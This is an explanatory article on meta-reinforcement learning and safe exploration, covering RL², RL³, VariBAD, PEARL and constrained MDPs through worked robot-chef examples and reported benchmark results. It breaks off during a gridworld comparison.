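# Learned exploration in meta-reinforcement learning and the problem of keeping it safe

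## What it means for an agent to learn how to explore

Meta-reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains an agent on many related problems so that it can learn a new one quickly. An agent is any program that acts, observes the result and adjusts, such as one that drives a robot arm, plays a game or operates other software. To learn a new problem quickly, the agent has to explore, which means trying things to find out which problem it is facing. A programmer decides how the agent explores in most reinforcement learning, but in meta-reinforcement learning the agent also learns this through training. This can make learning much faster. It also means that no programmer wrote the exploration procedure, which matters a good deal when some of the things an agent might try are harmful.

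*A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2025) illustrates the field with a robot chef arriving in a new home. Every kitchen is laid out differently, so the robot has to find things like the pots and spices. Training it from scratch there would take too long, and its random behaviour early in training could be dangerous. Instead, it is trained beforehand in many other kitchens, so that it arrives with a method for getting to know a new one. The tutorial calls this example aspirational, and the robotics work it cites addresses narrower problems, such as manipulating objects and walking.

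### The reinforcement learning loop

At each step $t$ in reinforcement learning, the agent observes the state $s_t$ of its environment and picks an action $a_t$. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward $r_t$, a numerical score for that step. The agent's policy, $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. After $T$ steps the episode ends and the environment resets. For the robot chef, an episode might be one meal, with the reward depending on how the meal turns out.

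The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The goal, as Murphy (2024) puts it in *Reinforcement Learning*, is to choose the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less. The sum inside the brackets is the episode's return.

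A reinforcement learner sees only the consequences of the actions it takes, and nobody tells it which action would have been best. A program that learns to classify photographs, by contrast, gets the correct label for each one. For this reason, *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey by Kaelbling and colleagues, treats the need to explore as a major difference between the two kinds of learning. The simplest case is the bandit problem, named after slot machines. Suppose an agent tries each of two machines once, and the better machine happens to pay nothing while the worse one pays a coin. An agent that always repeats whatever has paid best so far will stay at the worse machine for good, because it never tries the other one again and so can't find out that it is better.

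### Exploration rules that a designer can write

The simplest remedy is to have the agent sometimes act at random. Under the epsilon-greedy rule, the agent picks a random action with a small probability $\varepsilon$, say 5% or 10%, and otherwise takes the action it currently rates highest. The rule takes one line of code and can be used in any environment with a list of possible actions.

$\varepsilon$-greedy exploration ignores nearly everything the agent has learned about what it doesn't know. A random action is as likely to repeat a test the agent has made a thousand times as to make a new one, and as likely to knock over a pan as to open a drawer. Actions chosen randomly one at a time also rarely form a useful sequence. Suppose an agent has four actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and a discovery requires five particular actions in a row, none of which the agent currently rates highest.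 Each has a 1 in 40 chance of being chosen, so the whole sequence has a chance of about 1 in 100 million.

Another common rule works through the objective. The designer adds an entropy bonus, a payment for keeping the policy's choices spread out:

$$J(\pi) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot|s_t)\big)\right], \qquad \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log \pi(a|s)$$

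Entropy $\mathcal{H}$ is zero when the policy always takes the same action and largest when all actions are equally likely; the weight $\alpha$ sets how strongly entropy is rewarded. This keeps a policy from settling on one behavior too early. But the bonus depends on the policy's randomness, not on what the agent has yet to find out. A robot that acts randomly in front of a cabinet it has opened every day for a year gets the same bonus as one that acts just as randomly in front of a cabinet it has never opened. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) contrasts entropy bonuses with methods that reward the agent for visiting states it is uncertain about.

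Neither rule uses experience from earlier environments to guide exploration in a new one. A person who has cooked in twenty kitchens will look for the cutlery in the top drawer near the counter, but an epsilon-greedy robot in its twenty-first kitchen starts with random movements, as it did in the first.

### Training on many tasks

Meta-reinforcement learning supplies the missing experience by training the agent on tasks drawn from a distribution $p(\mathcal{M})$. Each task $\mathcal{M}$ is one environment with its own dynamics and rewards. The tasks usually share the same states and actions, so the robot has the same body and sensors in every task while the locations of the pans vary. The agent spends one trial of several episodes in each task. It can use what it saw in earlier episodes until the trial ends and a new task begins.

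There are then two learning processes, one inside the other. Adaptation is what the agent does within a trial to improve on the task at hand. Meta-training is the long outer process that adjusts the agent's weights, the numerical parameters of its neural network, over many trials so that adaptation works better. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of the tutorial, write the adaptation procedure as a function $f_\theta$, which takes the data gathered so far in the trial and returns a policy. Meta-training searches for the parameters $\theta$ that maximize

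$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}\sim p(\mathcal{M})}\left[\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=K}^{H-1} G(\tau_k)\;\middle|\; f_\theta, \mathcal{M}\right]\right]$$

Here $H$ is the number of episodes in a trial, numbered from zero, and $G(\tau_k)$ is the return of episode $k$. The first $K$ episodes are free, meaning their returns don't count toward the score. A ruined first dinner lowers the score if $K=0$, but if $K=2$, only the dinners after the first two count. Beck and colleagues observe that a free period allows more risk-taking.

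The formula has no term for exploration, but it can still reward exploration because it scores the whole trial. Suppose the robot can either cook with the dented pan on the counter and earn 5 points per episode, or spend the first episode opening cabinets, earn nothing, and find a better pan that earns 8 points per episode from then on. With $K=0$ and no discounting, a trial of two episodes yields 10 points without the search and 8 with it. A trial of three yields 15 without the search and 16 with it, and the gap grows with every further episode. An algorithm that scores the whole trial therefore reinforces the search once trials are long enough, while one that scored each episode separately would penalize it.

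The break-even point also depends on the training kitchens. If only one kitchen in five contains a better pan, a search raises the expected score of each later meal from 5 to 5.6, and is worthwhile only in trials of ten or more meals. The right amount of exploring therefore depends on what the agent may find and how long it can use the discovery. In *VariBAD*, Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019) state the general principle that the ideal agent reduces its uncertainty only as far as doing so raises its expected return in the time available. It would not inspect the pictures on the wall, because knowing more about them would not improve its meals.

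Nobody has to prescribe the opening of cabinets. The trained policy does it within a trial because training rewarded such probing, which is called inner exploration. Some designer-written rules are still needed, because the meta-training algorithm must find the cabinet-opening policy before it can reinforce it. It finds better policies through outer exploration, which is variation that the algorithm adds to behaviour, for example with an entropy bonus. Beck and colleagues call this meta-exploration. The meta-training objective guarantees that a good explorer would score well, but not that training will find one, and they report that finding one can take a great many samples when the required search is complicated.

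Beck and colleagues give the example of an agent that must walk to a hidden goal somewhere on a circle. After meta-training, it adapts within a handful of episodes, while a standard algorithm starting from scratch may need hundreds of thousands of interactions. But meta-training uses much more data than ordinary training, and it fits the adaptation procedure to the training tasks. For example, a robot trained in kitchens that nearly all had good pans will keep searching for one in a home that has none.

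### Two routes to adaptation

The function $f_\theta$ can take very different forms. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) divides the field into gradient-based methods, which change the agent's weights during adaptation, and memory-based methods, which keep them fixed.

The landmark of the gradient-based family is Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, or MAML, by Chelsea Finn and colleagues. It meta-learns a starting point. The agent enters task $i$ with initial weights $w$, collects a batch of episodes $B_i$, and takes an ordinary policy-gradient step, a small change to the weights in the direction that increases the estimated return $\hat{J}$:

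$$w_i = w + \alpha\, \nabla_w \hat{J}(w; B_i)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the size of the step. The agent then collects a second batch $B_i'$ with the updated weights $w_i$. Meta-training looks at how well that updated policy did, sums over tasks, and moves the starting point accordingly, with a step size $\beta$ of its own:

$$w \leftarrow w + \beta\, \nabla_w \sum_i \hat{J}(w_i; B_i')$$

The gradient in this last line passes back through the adaptation step. MAML therefore optimizes for weights from which one step of learning leads to good performance in whichever kitchen the robot is in, rather than weights that perform well on average over all kitchens.

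Exploration matters in the first batch, $B_i$, because the actions in it determine what the update can learn from. A starting policy that gathers informative data should therefore get credit for the later improvement, and the exact gradient includes terms for this credit. According to Beck and colleagues, practitioners often drop these terms because they make the gradient estimate noisy, but doing so removes the part of the signal that teaches the agent to gather useful data.

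Memory-based methods keep the weights fixed after meta-training and update only a record of the trial. RL², for example, uses a recurrent neural network whose internal state carries over from one episode to the next. Each action can depend on everything the agent has seen in the task so far, so behaviour can change after a single step.

Beck and colleagues compare the two families using the example of a hot stove. A gradient-based robot may touch the stove several times before it has enough data for a reliable update. A memory-based robot can learn to touch a hot surface at most once, although for some hazards even one touch is too many. But if no training kitchen had a stove, the memory-based robot is unlikely to learn to use one. The gradient-based robot can still learn with enough data, because policy-gradient steps work, if slowly, on tasks outside meta-training. This guarantee is weak,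 since an update computed from a limited sample can make the policy worse.

### Costs, budgets and prices

A designer who wants the robot to break fewer dishes could subtract points for each breakage, but the right penalty is hard to choose. Suppose the robot can rush, which earns 10 points per meal and breaks four dishes, or take care, which earns 6 points and breaks none. The owner will accept an average of one broken dish per meal. If the penalty is below 1 point per dish, rushing always scores higher, so the robot breaks four dishes per meal. If the penalty is above 1 point, the robot never rushes, even though the owner would accept some breakage. The designer cannot know this threshold in advance, and it will be different in another kitchen.

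Safe reinforcement learning usually keeps harm out of the reward and counts it separately. A cost $c(s,a)$ measures harm at each step, and a budget $d$ limits its expected total. A task with these additions is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the standard problem, which for a single cost reads

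$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d$$

A policy that satisfies the constraint is called feasible, and the formulation assumes that at least one exists. In the example, a robot that rushes through one meal in four and takes care with the rest breaks one dish per meal on average and earns 7 points, which is the best feasible result. Kushwaha and colleagues explain that the best policy in a CMDP may have to randomize, as the robot does here between two ways of cooking, to meet its limits exactly.

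To find such a policy, most algorithms let the penalty adjust itself. They introduce a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, which acts as a price on cost, and solve

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \big[\, J(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\,\big]$$

In practice two updates alternate. The policy trains as in ordinary reinforcement learning, but on the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost. Then the price moves, with a step size $\eta$:

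$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big)$$

The penalty $\lambda$ for each broken dish rises when the robot breaks more dishes than the budget allows and falls when it breaks fewer. In the example, $\lambda$ ends up hovering around 1, where rushing and taking care both give a value of 7 in the bracket, which is also the score of the best feasible mixture. This agreement between the penalized problem and the original one is a general property of CMDPs called a zero duality gap. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) cites this property as the reason the method converges to the optimal policy in the limit of infinite data.

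The guarantee no longer holds with finite data. If the penalty weight starts too low, the update rule raises it only after the measured cost has exceeded the budget, so the robot breaks dishes before the penalty is large enough to deter it. Near the end of training, the weight may still oscillate around 1, and stopping while it is below 1 produces a robot that always rushes.

The budget also applies only to an average, so the best feasible robot in the example satisfies the constraint even though it breaks four dishes, four times the budget, in a quarter of its meals. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) makes the same point about software agents: a limit on expected cost does not directly express whether an individual request stays within its budget. Kushwaha and colleagues describe a stricter constraint, which must hold at every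 step, for cases where a single violation does lasting damage, as when a robot arm exceeds the force its motors can bear. Learning under this constraint is harder, and engineers often enforce it with a separate filter that blocks unsafe actions.

All of this assumes one task. Across a distribution of tasks, the dynamics and costs vary, and so does the set of feasible policies. A robot that stays within its cost budget while searching cabinets of steel bowls may far exceed it by searching cabinets of wine glasses the same way, and at the start of a trial it does not know which kitchen it is in.

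## RL²: exploration learned by a recurrent network

A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen can work out which kitchen it is in only by acting and keeping track of the results. In November 2016, two groups working in parallel showed that a recurrent neural network can learn to do this. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman et al., 2016) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson et al., 2016) both fed the network its own past actions and rewards and trained it on many tasks with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The name RL² refers to two reinforcement learning algorithms, the slow one used for meta-training and the fast one that the trained network carries out within each trial. The tasks were small, but researchers still build on the design.

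### What enters the network and what stays in it

A recurrent network has a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at every step and feeds back into itself. In Duan and colleagues' version, the input at step $t$ consists of the current observation $s_t$, the previous action $a_{t-1}$, the reward $r_{t-1}$ that followed it, and a flag $d_{t-1}$, which is 1 if that step ended an episode and 0 otherwise. The network combines these with its previous hidden state and outputs a probability for each action:

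$$h_t = g_\theta(h_{t-1},\, s_t,\, a_{t-1},\, r_{t-1},\, d_{t-1}), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\,|\,h_t)$$

Duan and colleagues used a gated recurrent unit (GRU) for $g_\theta$, and Wang and colleagues used a long short-term memory (LSTM). Both use learned gates to control how much of the old state is kept at each update.

An ordinary policy needs only the observation. In an unknown task, the network also needs its past actions and rewards, because they are the evidence about which task it is in. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the input, performance on every bandit task fell to chance. The flag distinguishes a reset from a move. Without it, a robot returned to the kitchen door by a reset could mistake this for an effect of its last action.

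The hidden state stores what the robot has learned about the current kitchen. It persists when the environment resets at the end of an episode, so the place where the robot found a pan during the first dinner can still guide it during the second. It returns to its starting value at the end of the trial, because the pans are elsewhere in the next kitchen. Only the weights carry over between trials, and they store what the training kitchens have in common.

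The outer algorithm maximizes the expected discounted reward of the whole trial, with no free episodes ($K=0$). Duan and colleagues used Trust Region Policy Optimization, a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. Beck and colleagues explain that a general-purpose algorithm is enough because one can treat the identity of the task as a hidden part of the environment and the whole trial as one long episode. The best policy then depends on the history of observations, and a recurrent network can represent such a policy. RL² has no separate component for estimating the task, unlike VariBAD, which learns an explicit belief about it.

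### Tests on bandits, random tasks and a maze

Duan and colleagues first trained the network on bandits. Each arm paid 1 with some probability and otherwise 0, and the experimenters drew these probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1 for every new trial. They compared the trained network with algorithms that mathematicians had designed for this problem:

- The Gittins index gives each arm a single number that reflects both its past payoffs and the value of learning more about it. Pulling the arm with the highest index is Bayes-optimal when trials never end and rewards lose value at a constant rate.
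- UCB1 adds a bonus to each arm's average payoff, $\hat\mu_i + c\sqrt{2\log t / T_i}$, where $T_i$ is the number of times the agent has pulled arm $i$. Rarely pulled arms get a larger bonus.
- Thompson sampling draws a plausible payoff probability for each arm from the current belief and pulls the arm with the highest draw.

The table gives the average total reward over 1,000 new bandits.

| Arms | Pulls | Random | Gittins | UCB1 | Thompson | RL² |
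|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 82.8 | 82.4 | 76.7 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 100 | 49.8 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 64.5 | 84.9 |
| 10 | 500 | 249.0 | 437.8 | 437.1 | 429.5 | 432.5 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 463.7 | 457.6 | 427.2 | 438.9 |

RL² can slightly outperform the Gittins index in short trials because the index assumes trials that never end, and because the experimenters had to approximate it. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² falls about 5% behind. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate the choices of the Gittins method, and it then matched that method's score. The network could therefore represent a better strategy, but the outer reinforcement learning algorithm had failed to find it. The discount factor of 0.99 may have contributed, since it gives a reward 400 pulls away less than 2% of the weight of an immediate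 one.

The pattern was similar on Markov decision processes with randomly drawn rewards and transitions, each with 10 states, 5 actions and episodes of 10 steps. In trials of 10 episodes, RL² earned 156.2 points and the best human-designed algorithm earned 150.2. In trials of 100 episodes, RL² fell behind, with 1,913.7 points to the best alternative's 1,973.9. Duan and colleagues suggest that RL² does well in short trials because it stops exploring sooner. Ten episodes yield too little data to estimate the whole environment, so an algorithm that keeps trying to do so wastes steps.

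In the third test, the agent had to find a target in a maze that it saw only through first-person images. It earned 1 point for reaching the target and lost 0.04 per step. The layout and target stayed the same for both episodes of a trial, so a good agent would search in the first and go straight to the target in the second. In 1,000 new small mazes, successful runs took an average of 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. In mazes larger than any used in training, the averages were 180.1 and 151.8.

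This shows that the network used what it had seen, though imperfectly. In some trials it reached the target in the first episode, then searched for it again in the second. When the experimenters extended trials to five episodes, the network reached the target no faster in the later episodes than in the second. The figures come from the best training run, and results varied greatly with the random initial weights. A likely reason is that searching brings no reward until the network can use what it finds, and it cannot practise using information it has not yet gathered. DREAM addresses this problem by training the explorer separately.

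### A bandit in which information has a price

In these tests, an agent learns about an arm or a corridor by trying it for a possible reward. Wang and colleagues built a bandit in which the informative action always pays poorly. It has eleven arms, and each trial lasts five pulls, with payoffs fixed within the trial. One of the first ten arms, the target, pays 5, and the other nine pay 1. The target changes at random between trials. The eleventh arm pays a tenth of the target's number, so a payoff of 0.2 means that arm 2 is the target.

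On the first pull, arm 11 pays 0.55 on average and any other arm 1.4. An agent that always goes for the highest expected immediate reward therefore never touches arm 11. It tries the other arms one after another until it hits the target, which by pull $t$ has happened with probability $t/10$. Its expected total is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{5}\left(1 + 4\cdot\frac{t}{10}\right) = 11$$

An agent that starts with arm 11 and then pulls the target four times earns $0.55 + 4 \times 5 = 20.55$. It gives up 0.85 points on the first pull and gains more than 10 on the rest.

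The trained network played exactly this strategy. Thompson sampling did not, even with the true prior, because it only pulls arms that might be the best, and arm 11 never is. UCB did even worse because it tries every arm once, even after finding the target.

The network was not told that arm 11 was informative, but this was true in every training trial, so the outer algorithm could build it into the weights. The hidden state only had to hold the number of the target. This limits the result, because a network trained this way would presumably also start with arm 11 in a bandit where that arm revealed nothing, and give up reward for information it could not get.

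### How close the learned strategy comes to the optimum

Bayes-optimal exploration is by definition the behaviour that maximizes the outer algorithm's objective, with the training distribution as the prior. However, training is not guaranteed to find this behaviour.

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) checked this on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, all 20 steps long and simple enough for the optimal strategy to be known. After training, the LSTM agents were almost indistinguishable from the optimal ones. In the bandits they earned nearly the same reward as the optimal agents, and separate training runs converged on the same behaviour.

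Mikulik and colleagues also compared the LSTM's internal states with those of an optimal agent. For a bandit with payoffs of 0 or 1, the optimal agent only has to count each arm's successes and failures. The researchers trained one network to translate the LSTM's hidden state into these counts, and another to translate the counts into hidden states. The optimal agent could reproduce the LSTM's outputs from the translated states, but the LSTM did not always reproduce the optimal agent's. The researchers think this is because the LSTM stores more than it needs. For example, the same successes and failures in a different order give the same counts, but may leave the LSTM in a different state. The similarity of states is weak evidence, because untrained networks also scored well on this measure in the bandit tasks. The match in behaviour is more convincing, although it covers only short tasks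 with known solutions. The researchers add that in harder tasks the network may be unable to represent the optimal policy, or training may not converge to it.

Even a perfectly Bayes-optimal agent may not be what a designer wants. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that such an agent is neutral to risk because it considers only expected return. It would choose an even chance of 0 or 2.1 points over a certain 1 point. It is also neutral to ambiguity, so it acts in a situation unlike any in training as if the odds were known. The paper describes modified meta-training that makes agents sensitive to risk and ambiguity, and notes that this sensitivity can be an advantage where safety is critical.

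### Unfamiliar tasks and unreadable strategies

Wang and colleagues tested agents on tasks that differed from their training tasks. They trained some agents on two-armed bandits whose payoff probabilities always added up to 1, so evidence that one arm was poor was also evidence that the other was good. These agents did about as well as the Gittins index on bandits of this kind, and better than agents trained on independent arms. But they did worse than those agents when the arms were independent, because they kept using what they saw of one arm to judge the other.

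It is also hard to tell what a trained network has learned. In another of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the agent first chooses between two actions. Action 1 leads to state A 75% of the time and to state B otherwise, and action 2 does the reverse. In each trial, one of the two states gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. Suppose the agent takes action 2, lands in state A, the less likely result, and receives a reward. A learner that simply repeats rewarded actions will choose action 2 again, whereas a planner will switch to action 1, which leads to A more often. The trained network switched. Neuroscientists conventionally take this as a sign of planning, but Wang and colleagues warn that a learner without any planning can make the same choices if it represents its situation in a suitable way, and they suspect that their network worked like this.

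The two mechanisms produce the same behavior in this task but may differ in others, so watching the agent in its training tasks doesn't show what it will do elsewhere. Mikulik and colleagues could learn more because they had a known optimal agent to compare against, which most tasks lack.

### RL³: adding values from an ordinary algorithm

Bhatia, Nashed and Zilberstein (2023), in *RL³*, try to fix the weakness on long trials and unfamiliar tasks by running a conventional reinforcement learning algorithm alongside the network. During a trial, this algorithm keeps a table of the transitions and rewards seen so far. From the table it estimates the value of each action, meaning the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible:

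$$\hat Q(s,a) = \hat R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s'|s,a)\, \max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a')$$

At every step, the network receives the usual RL² inputs, these values for the current state, and the number of times the agent has tried each action in that state. The values and counts reset in each new task.

The estimates condense a history of any length into a few numbers per state, and the order of events does not affect them. The calculation is the same in every task, including tasks unlike those in training. Bhatia and colleagues prove that after enough steps in a task, choosing the action with the highest estimate is optimal, so the agent could then ignore its history. The proof relies on the estimates converging, which requires sufficient exploration of the states and actions. It doesn't establish how well the agent performs before then.

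In the comparison, RL² used a transformer, which can access individual past steps, instead of a recurrent network. On five-armed bandits with 500 pulls, RL² and RL³ scored practically the same (392.1 and 393.2 points). On random Markov decision processes, they were close up to about 500 steps. In longer trials RL³ kept improving while RL² got worse, and RL³ also did better on unfamiliar tasks. The differences were largest in grid mazes. On 13-by-13 grids, RL³ matched RL² with 30% of the training iterations. With most of the randomness removed from the agent's movements, both methods scored higher, but RL³'s score rose 80% more than RL²'s.

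The extra algorithm roughly doubled the computation per trial on these grids. A coarser version, which merged neighbouring squares, added only about 10% and kept most of the benefit. RL³ has worked only in small environments with discrete states, and the reported results come from the median of three training runs. Some squares were deadly, but the only penalty for entering them was a loss of 100 points, so the experiments do not test whether either agent could respect a separate limit on harm.

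### Where recurrent memory stands now

Transformers have replaced recurrent networks in many of the larger agents since 2016. Hoppmann and Scholz treat RL² as an early step towards one of these, Google DeepMind's Adaptive Agent. Recurrent networks remain competitive in moderately sized agents. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow (2025)* compared memory designs on ordinary reinforcement learning tasks with hidden information. LSTMs ran fastest and scored slightly higher than transformers on histories of about 160 steps.

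*Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) directly tests how meta-reinforcement learning agents perform when trials run longer than in training. The agents repeatedly search a dark room for a hidden key and then a door. They all trained on 500-step trials, in which a GRU opened 29.6 doors per trial and a transformer with access to its full history opened 27.4. In the last 500 steps of 4,000-step trials, the GRU opened 40.6 doors and the transformer 28.2. The GRU used 3.1 kilobytes of memory and the transformer 24.6 megabytes. A new design, which keeps up to 32 recent steps in full and rewrites a short summary of everything earlier, opened 46.0 doors over the same final 500 steps.

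The GRU did far worse when the key and the door moved every 500 steps and its hidden state carried over. It opened 1.6 doors per new layout, compared with 0.8 for the transformer and 9.4 for the new design. RL² assumes that the task stays the same until the hidden state resets, and in this test the agent received no signal that its knowledge was out of date.

RL² also does poorly on task families that never appeared in training. *METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) keeps the RL² inputs (observation, last action, last reward and end-of-episode flag) but replaces the hidden state with a small model that takes gradient steps during the trial. On Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, the METTA agent succeeded more than half the time on such families, and RL² did much worse.

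## VariBAD: exploring by tracking what is still unknown

An RL² agent stores what it has learned about its task in a hidden state that people cannot easily read. VariBAD, published by Luisa Zintgraf and colleagues in October 2019, instead uses one network to estimate which task the agent is in and how uncertain that estimate is, and a second network to choose actions based on the estimate. The name stands for variational Bayes-adaptive deep reinforcement learning. "Bayes-adaptive" refers to a theory from the 1960s that defines how an ideal agent would explore, and VariBAD is an attempt to approximate that behavior with neural networks.

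### The belief as part of the agent's situation

Suppose a better pan is in exactly one of four closed cabinets, and the robot has no reason to prefer any of them. There are then four possible tasks, and its belief $b_t$ gives each a probability of 1/4. After every step, Bayes' rule updates the belief:

$$b_{t+1}(\mathcal{M}) = \frac{b_t(\mathcal{M})\; p(s_{t+1}, r_t \,|\, s_t, a_t, \mathcal{M})}{\sum_{\mathcal{M}'} b_t(\mathcal{M}')\; p(s_{t+1}, r_t \,|\, s_t, a_t, \mathcal{M}')}$$

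The numerator multiplies the old probability of a task by the probability of the latest observation in that task. The denominator rescales the results so they add up to 1. If the robot opens cabinet A and finds it empty, the tasks' probabilities change from (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4) to (0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3). In poor light, the robot might overlook a pan one time in five. Seeing nothing in A would then lower A's probability to 0.05/0.8, or about 6%, and raise each of the others to about 31%.

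A Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process combines the physical state and the belief into a single hyper-state, $s^+_t = (s_t, b_t)$. The Bayes-optimal policy is the best policy for these hyper-states. It needs no exploration bonus, because a useful observation leads to a belief from which the agent can expect more reward.

Suppose again that the dented pan earns 5 points per meal and the better pan 8, that opening a cabinet uses up a whole meal, and that the light is good. With six meals left and four closed cabinets, the best plan that begins with a search earns 28.75 points on average, while using the dented pan for every meal earns 30. With six meals left and three closed cabinets, searching earns 32 on average. The robot should therefore search only in the second case, even though it may be standing in the same place in both. With seven meals left, it should search even if four cabinets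 are closed, because searching earns 36 points on average and the dented pan earns 35.

Four cabinets are few enough to work this out by hand. Zintgraf and colleagues explain in the 2021 journal version of *VariBAD* that in most tasks the designer does not know how to write down the possible reward and transition functions, and that the exact update is often too hard to compute. Even with a correct belief, planning through all the beliefs that might follow is usually infeasible.

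### How VariBAD learns a belief

VariBAD represents a task by a short list of numbers $m$, called a latent variable because nobody observes it directly. A recurrent network called the encoder takes the history $\tau_{:t}$ of states, actions and rewards and outputs a mean $\mu_t$ and a variance $\sigma_t^2$ for each number. These define a normal distribution $q_\phi(m|\tau_{:t})$, which serves as the belief. A low variance means little uncertainty in the encoder's estimate of that number.

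Nobody tells the encoder what $m$ should mean. It gets its meaning from a decoder, a network that takes a sample of $m$ and predicts the reward and next state for a given state and action. Encoder and decoder train together to make the states and rewards of a recorded trial of $N$ steps as probable as possible, given the actions. Computing that probability exactly would require averaging over every possible $m$, so VariBAD maximizes a lower bound on its logarithm:

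$$\log p_\theta(\tau_{:N}) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(m|\tau_{:t})}\big[\log p_\theta(\tau_{:N}|m)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(m|\tau_{:t})\,\|\,p(m)\big)$$

The first term on the right is higher when the decoder predicts well. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the belief has moved from a prior $p(m)$. VariBAD uses the belief from the previous step as this prior, beginning each trial with a standard normal distribution. A change in the belief therefore raises the objective only if it improves predictions by more than the divergence it adds. This resembles Bayes' rule, where each updated belief becomes the prior for the next update. But the bound above assumes a fixed prior, and the evidence for replacing it is experimental. With a fixed prior, the agent's uncertainty in a small test environment rose after it had found the goal, when it should have fallen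 to almost nothing.

At step $t$ the encoder receives only the past, but the decoder has to predict the whole trial, including steps the agent has not yet taken, which is possible because training uses recorded trials. When Zintgraf and colleagues had the decoder predict only the past, it learned to predict no reward anywhere until the agent had found the goal. This was correct for the places the agent had visited, and training did not penalize errors about the others. When the decoder predicted only the future, it gave some of the places already searched a chance of reward. Only the version that predicted both ruled out the visited places while still treating the unvisited ones as possible goal locations.

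The policy $\pi_\psi(a_t|s_t, \mu_t, \sigma_t^2)$ receives the uncertainty as an input along with the estimate, so it can learn to search when the variance is high and stop when it is low. The full objective adds the expected return to the bounds for all steps, written $\mathrm{ELBO}_t$ for "evidence lower bound":

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi,\theta,\psi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}\sim p(\mathcal{M})}\left[J(\psi,\phi) + \lambda \sum_{t=0}^{N} \mathrm{ELBO}_t(\phi,\theta)\right]$$

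Here $\lambda$ sets the importance of prediction and is unrelated to the multiplier on cost in a CMDP. After meta-training, the agent no longer uses the decoder. All network weights stay fixed, but the encoder still updates the belief after every step.

### Why the reward gradient stays out of the encoder

As written, the objective trains the encoder both to predict well and to help the policy earn reward. Zintgraf and colleagues usually block the reward gradient before it reaches the encoder, so that prediction alone shapes the belief. The two gradients can conflict, and combining them requires a well-chosen $\lambda$. Letting the reward gradient through helped slightly in a simulated task where a four-legged robot had to run in a given direction. When the robot had to reach a hidden goal instead, a badly chosen $\lambda$ hurt performance considerably.

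Blocking the gradient also speeds up training. The policy's training algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), passes over each batch of data several times. If these passes changed the encoder, it would have to reprocess every history on each pass. Letting the gradient through made training about 66% slower in the two robot tasks.

Without the decoder and its loss, VariBAD reduces to RL², where the recurrent network learns what to remember only from the reward gradient. Zintgraf and colleagues suspect that this is why RL² trained more slowly and less stably in their experiments.

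### PEARL: guess a task and act on the guess

Posterior sampling extends Thompson sampling from bandits to tasks with states. The agent draws one task at random from its belief, acts for an episode as if that were the true task, then updates the belief and draws again. This takes less computation than planning over beliefs because the agent only has to solve ordinary tasks.

*Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) introduces PEARL, a learned version of this. PEARL's encoder also outputs a normal distribution over a latent variable $z$, but the policy receives only one sample of $z$, which stays fixed for the episode. This makes the exploration coherent, so a robot that has guessed the third cabinet walks all the way to it. When Rakelly and colleagues replaced the distribution with a single best estimate, the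 agent could no longer find a hidden goal that gave reward only at close range.

PEARL also differs from VariBAD in training its encoder with a signal from the critic, a network that estimates the value of actions, because this worked better than predicting states and rewards. The encoder ignores the order of events, and the policy can learn from data collected by earlier versions of itself. PEARL therefore needed 20 to 100 times fewer samples in meta-training than earlier methods on six simulated locomotion benchmarks.

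The weakness of posterior sampling is that the agent never acts in order to learn. This is why Thompson sampling never pulled the informative arm in the eleven-armed bandit. Similarly, a robot that acts on a guess about one cabinet has no reason to choose a route that lets it check two others on the way.

### The gridworld comparison

Zintgraf and colleagues measured how much this hurts performance on a 5-by-5 grid. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and must find a goal hidden in any cell not next to the start. It gets 1 point for each step on the goal and loses 0.1 for each step elsewhere. An episode lasts 15 steps, after which the agent returns to the start while the goal stays put. The researchers trained VariBAD on trials of four episodes and tested it on trials of six.

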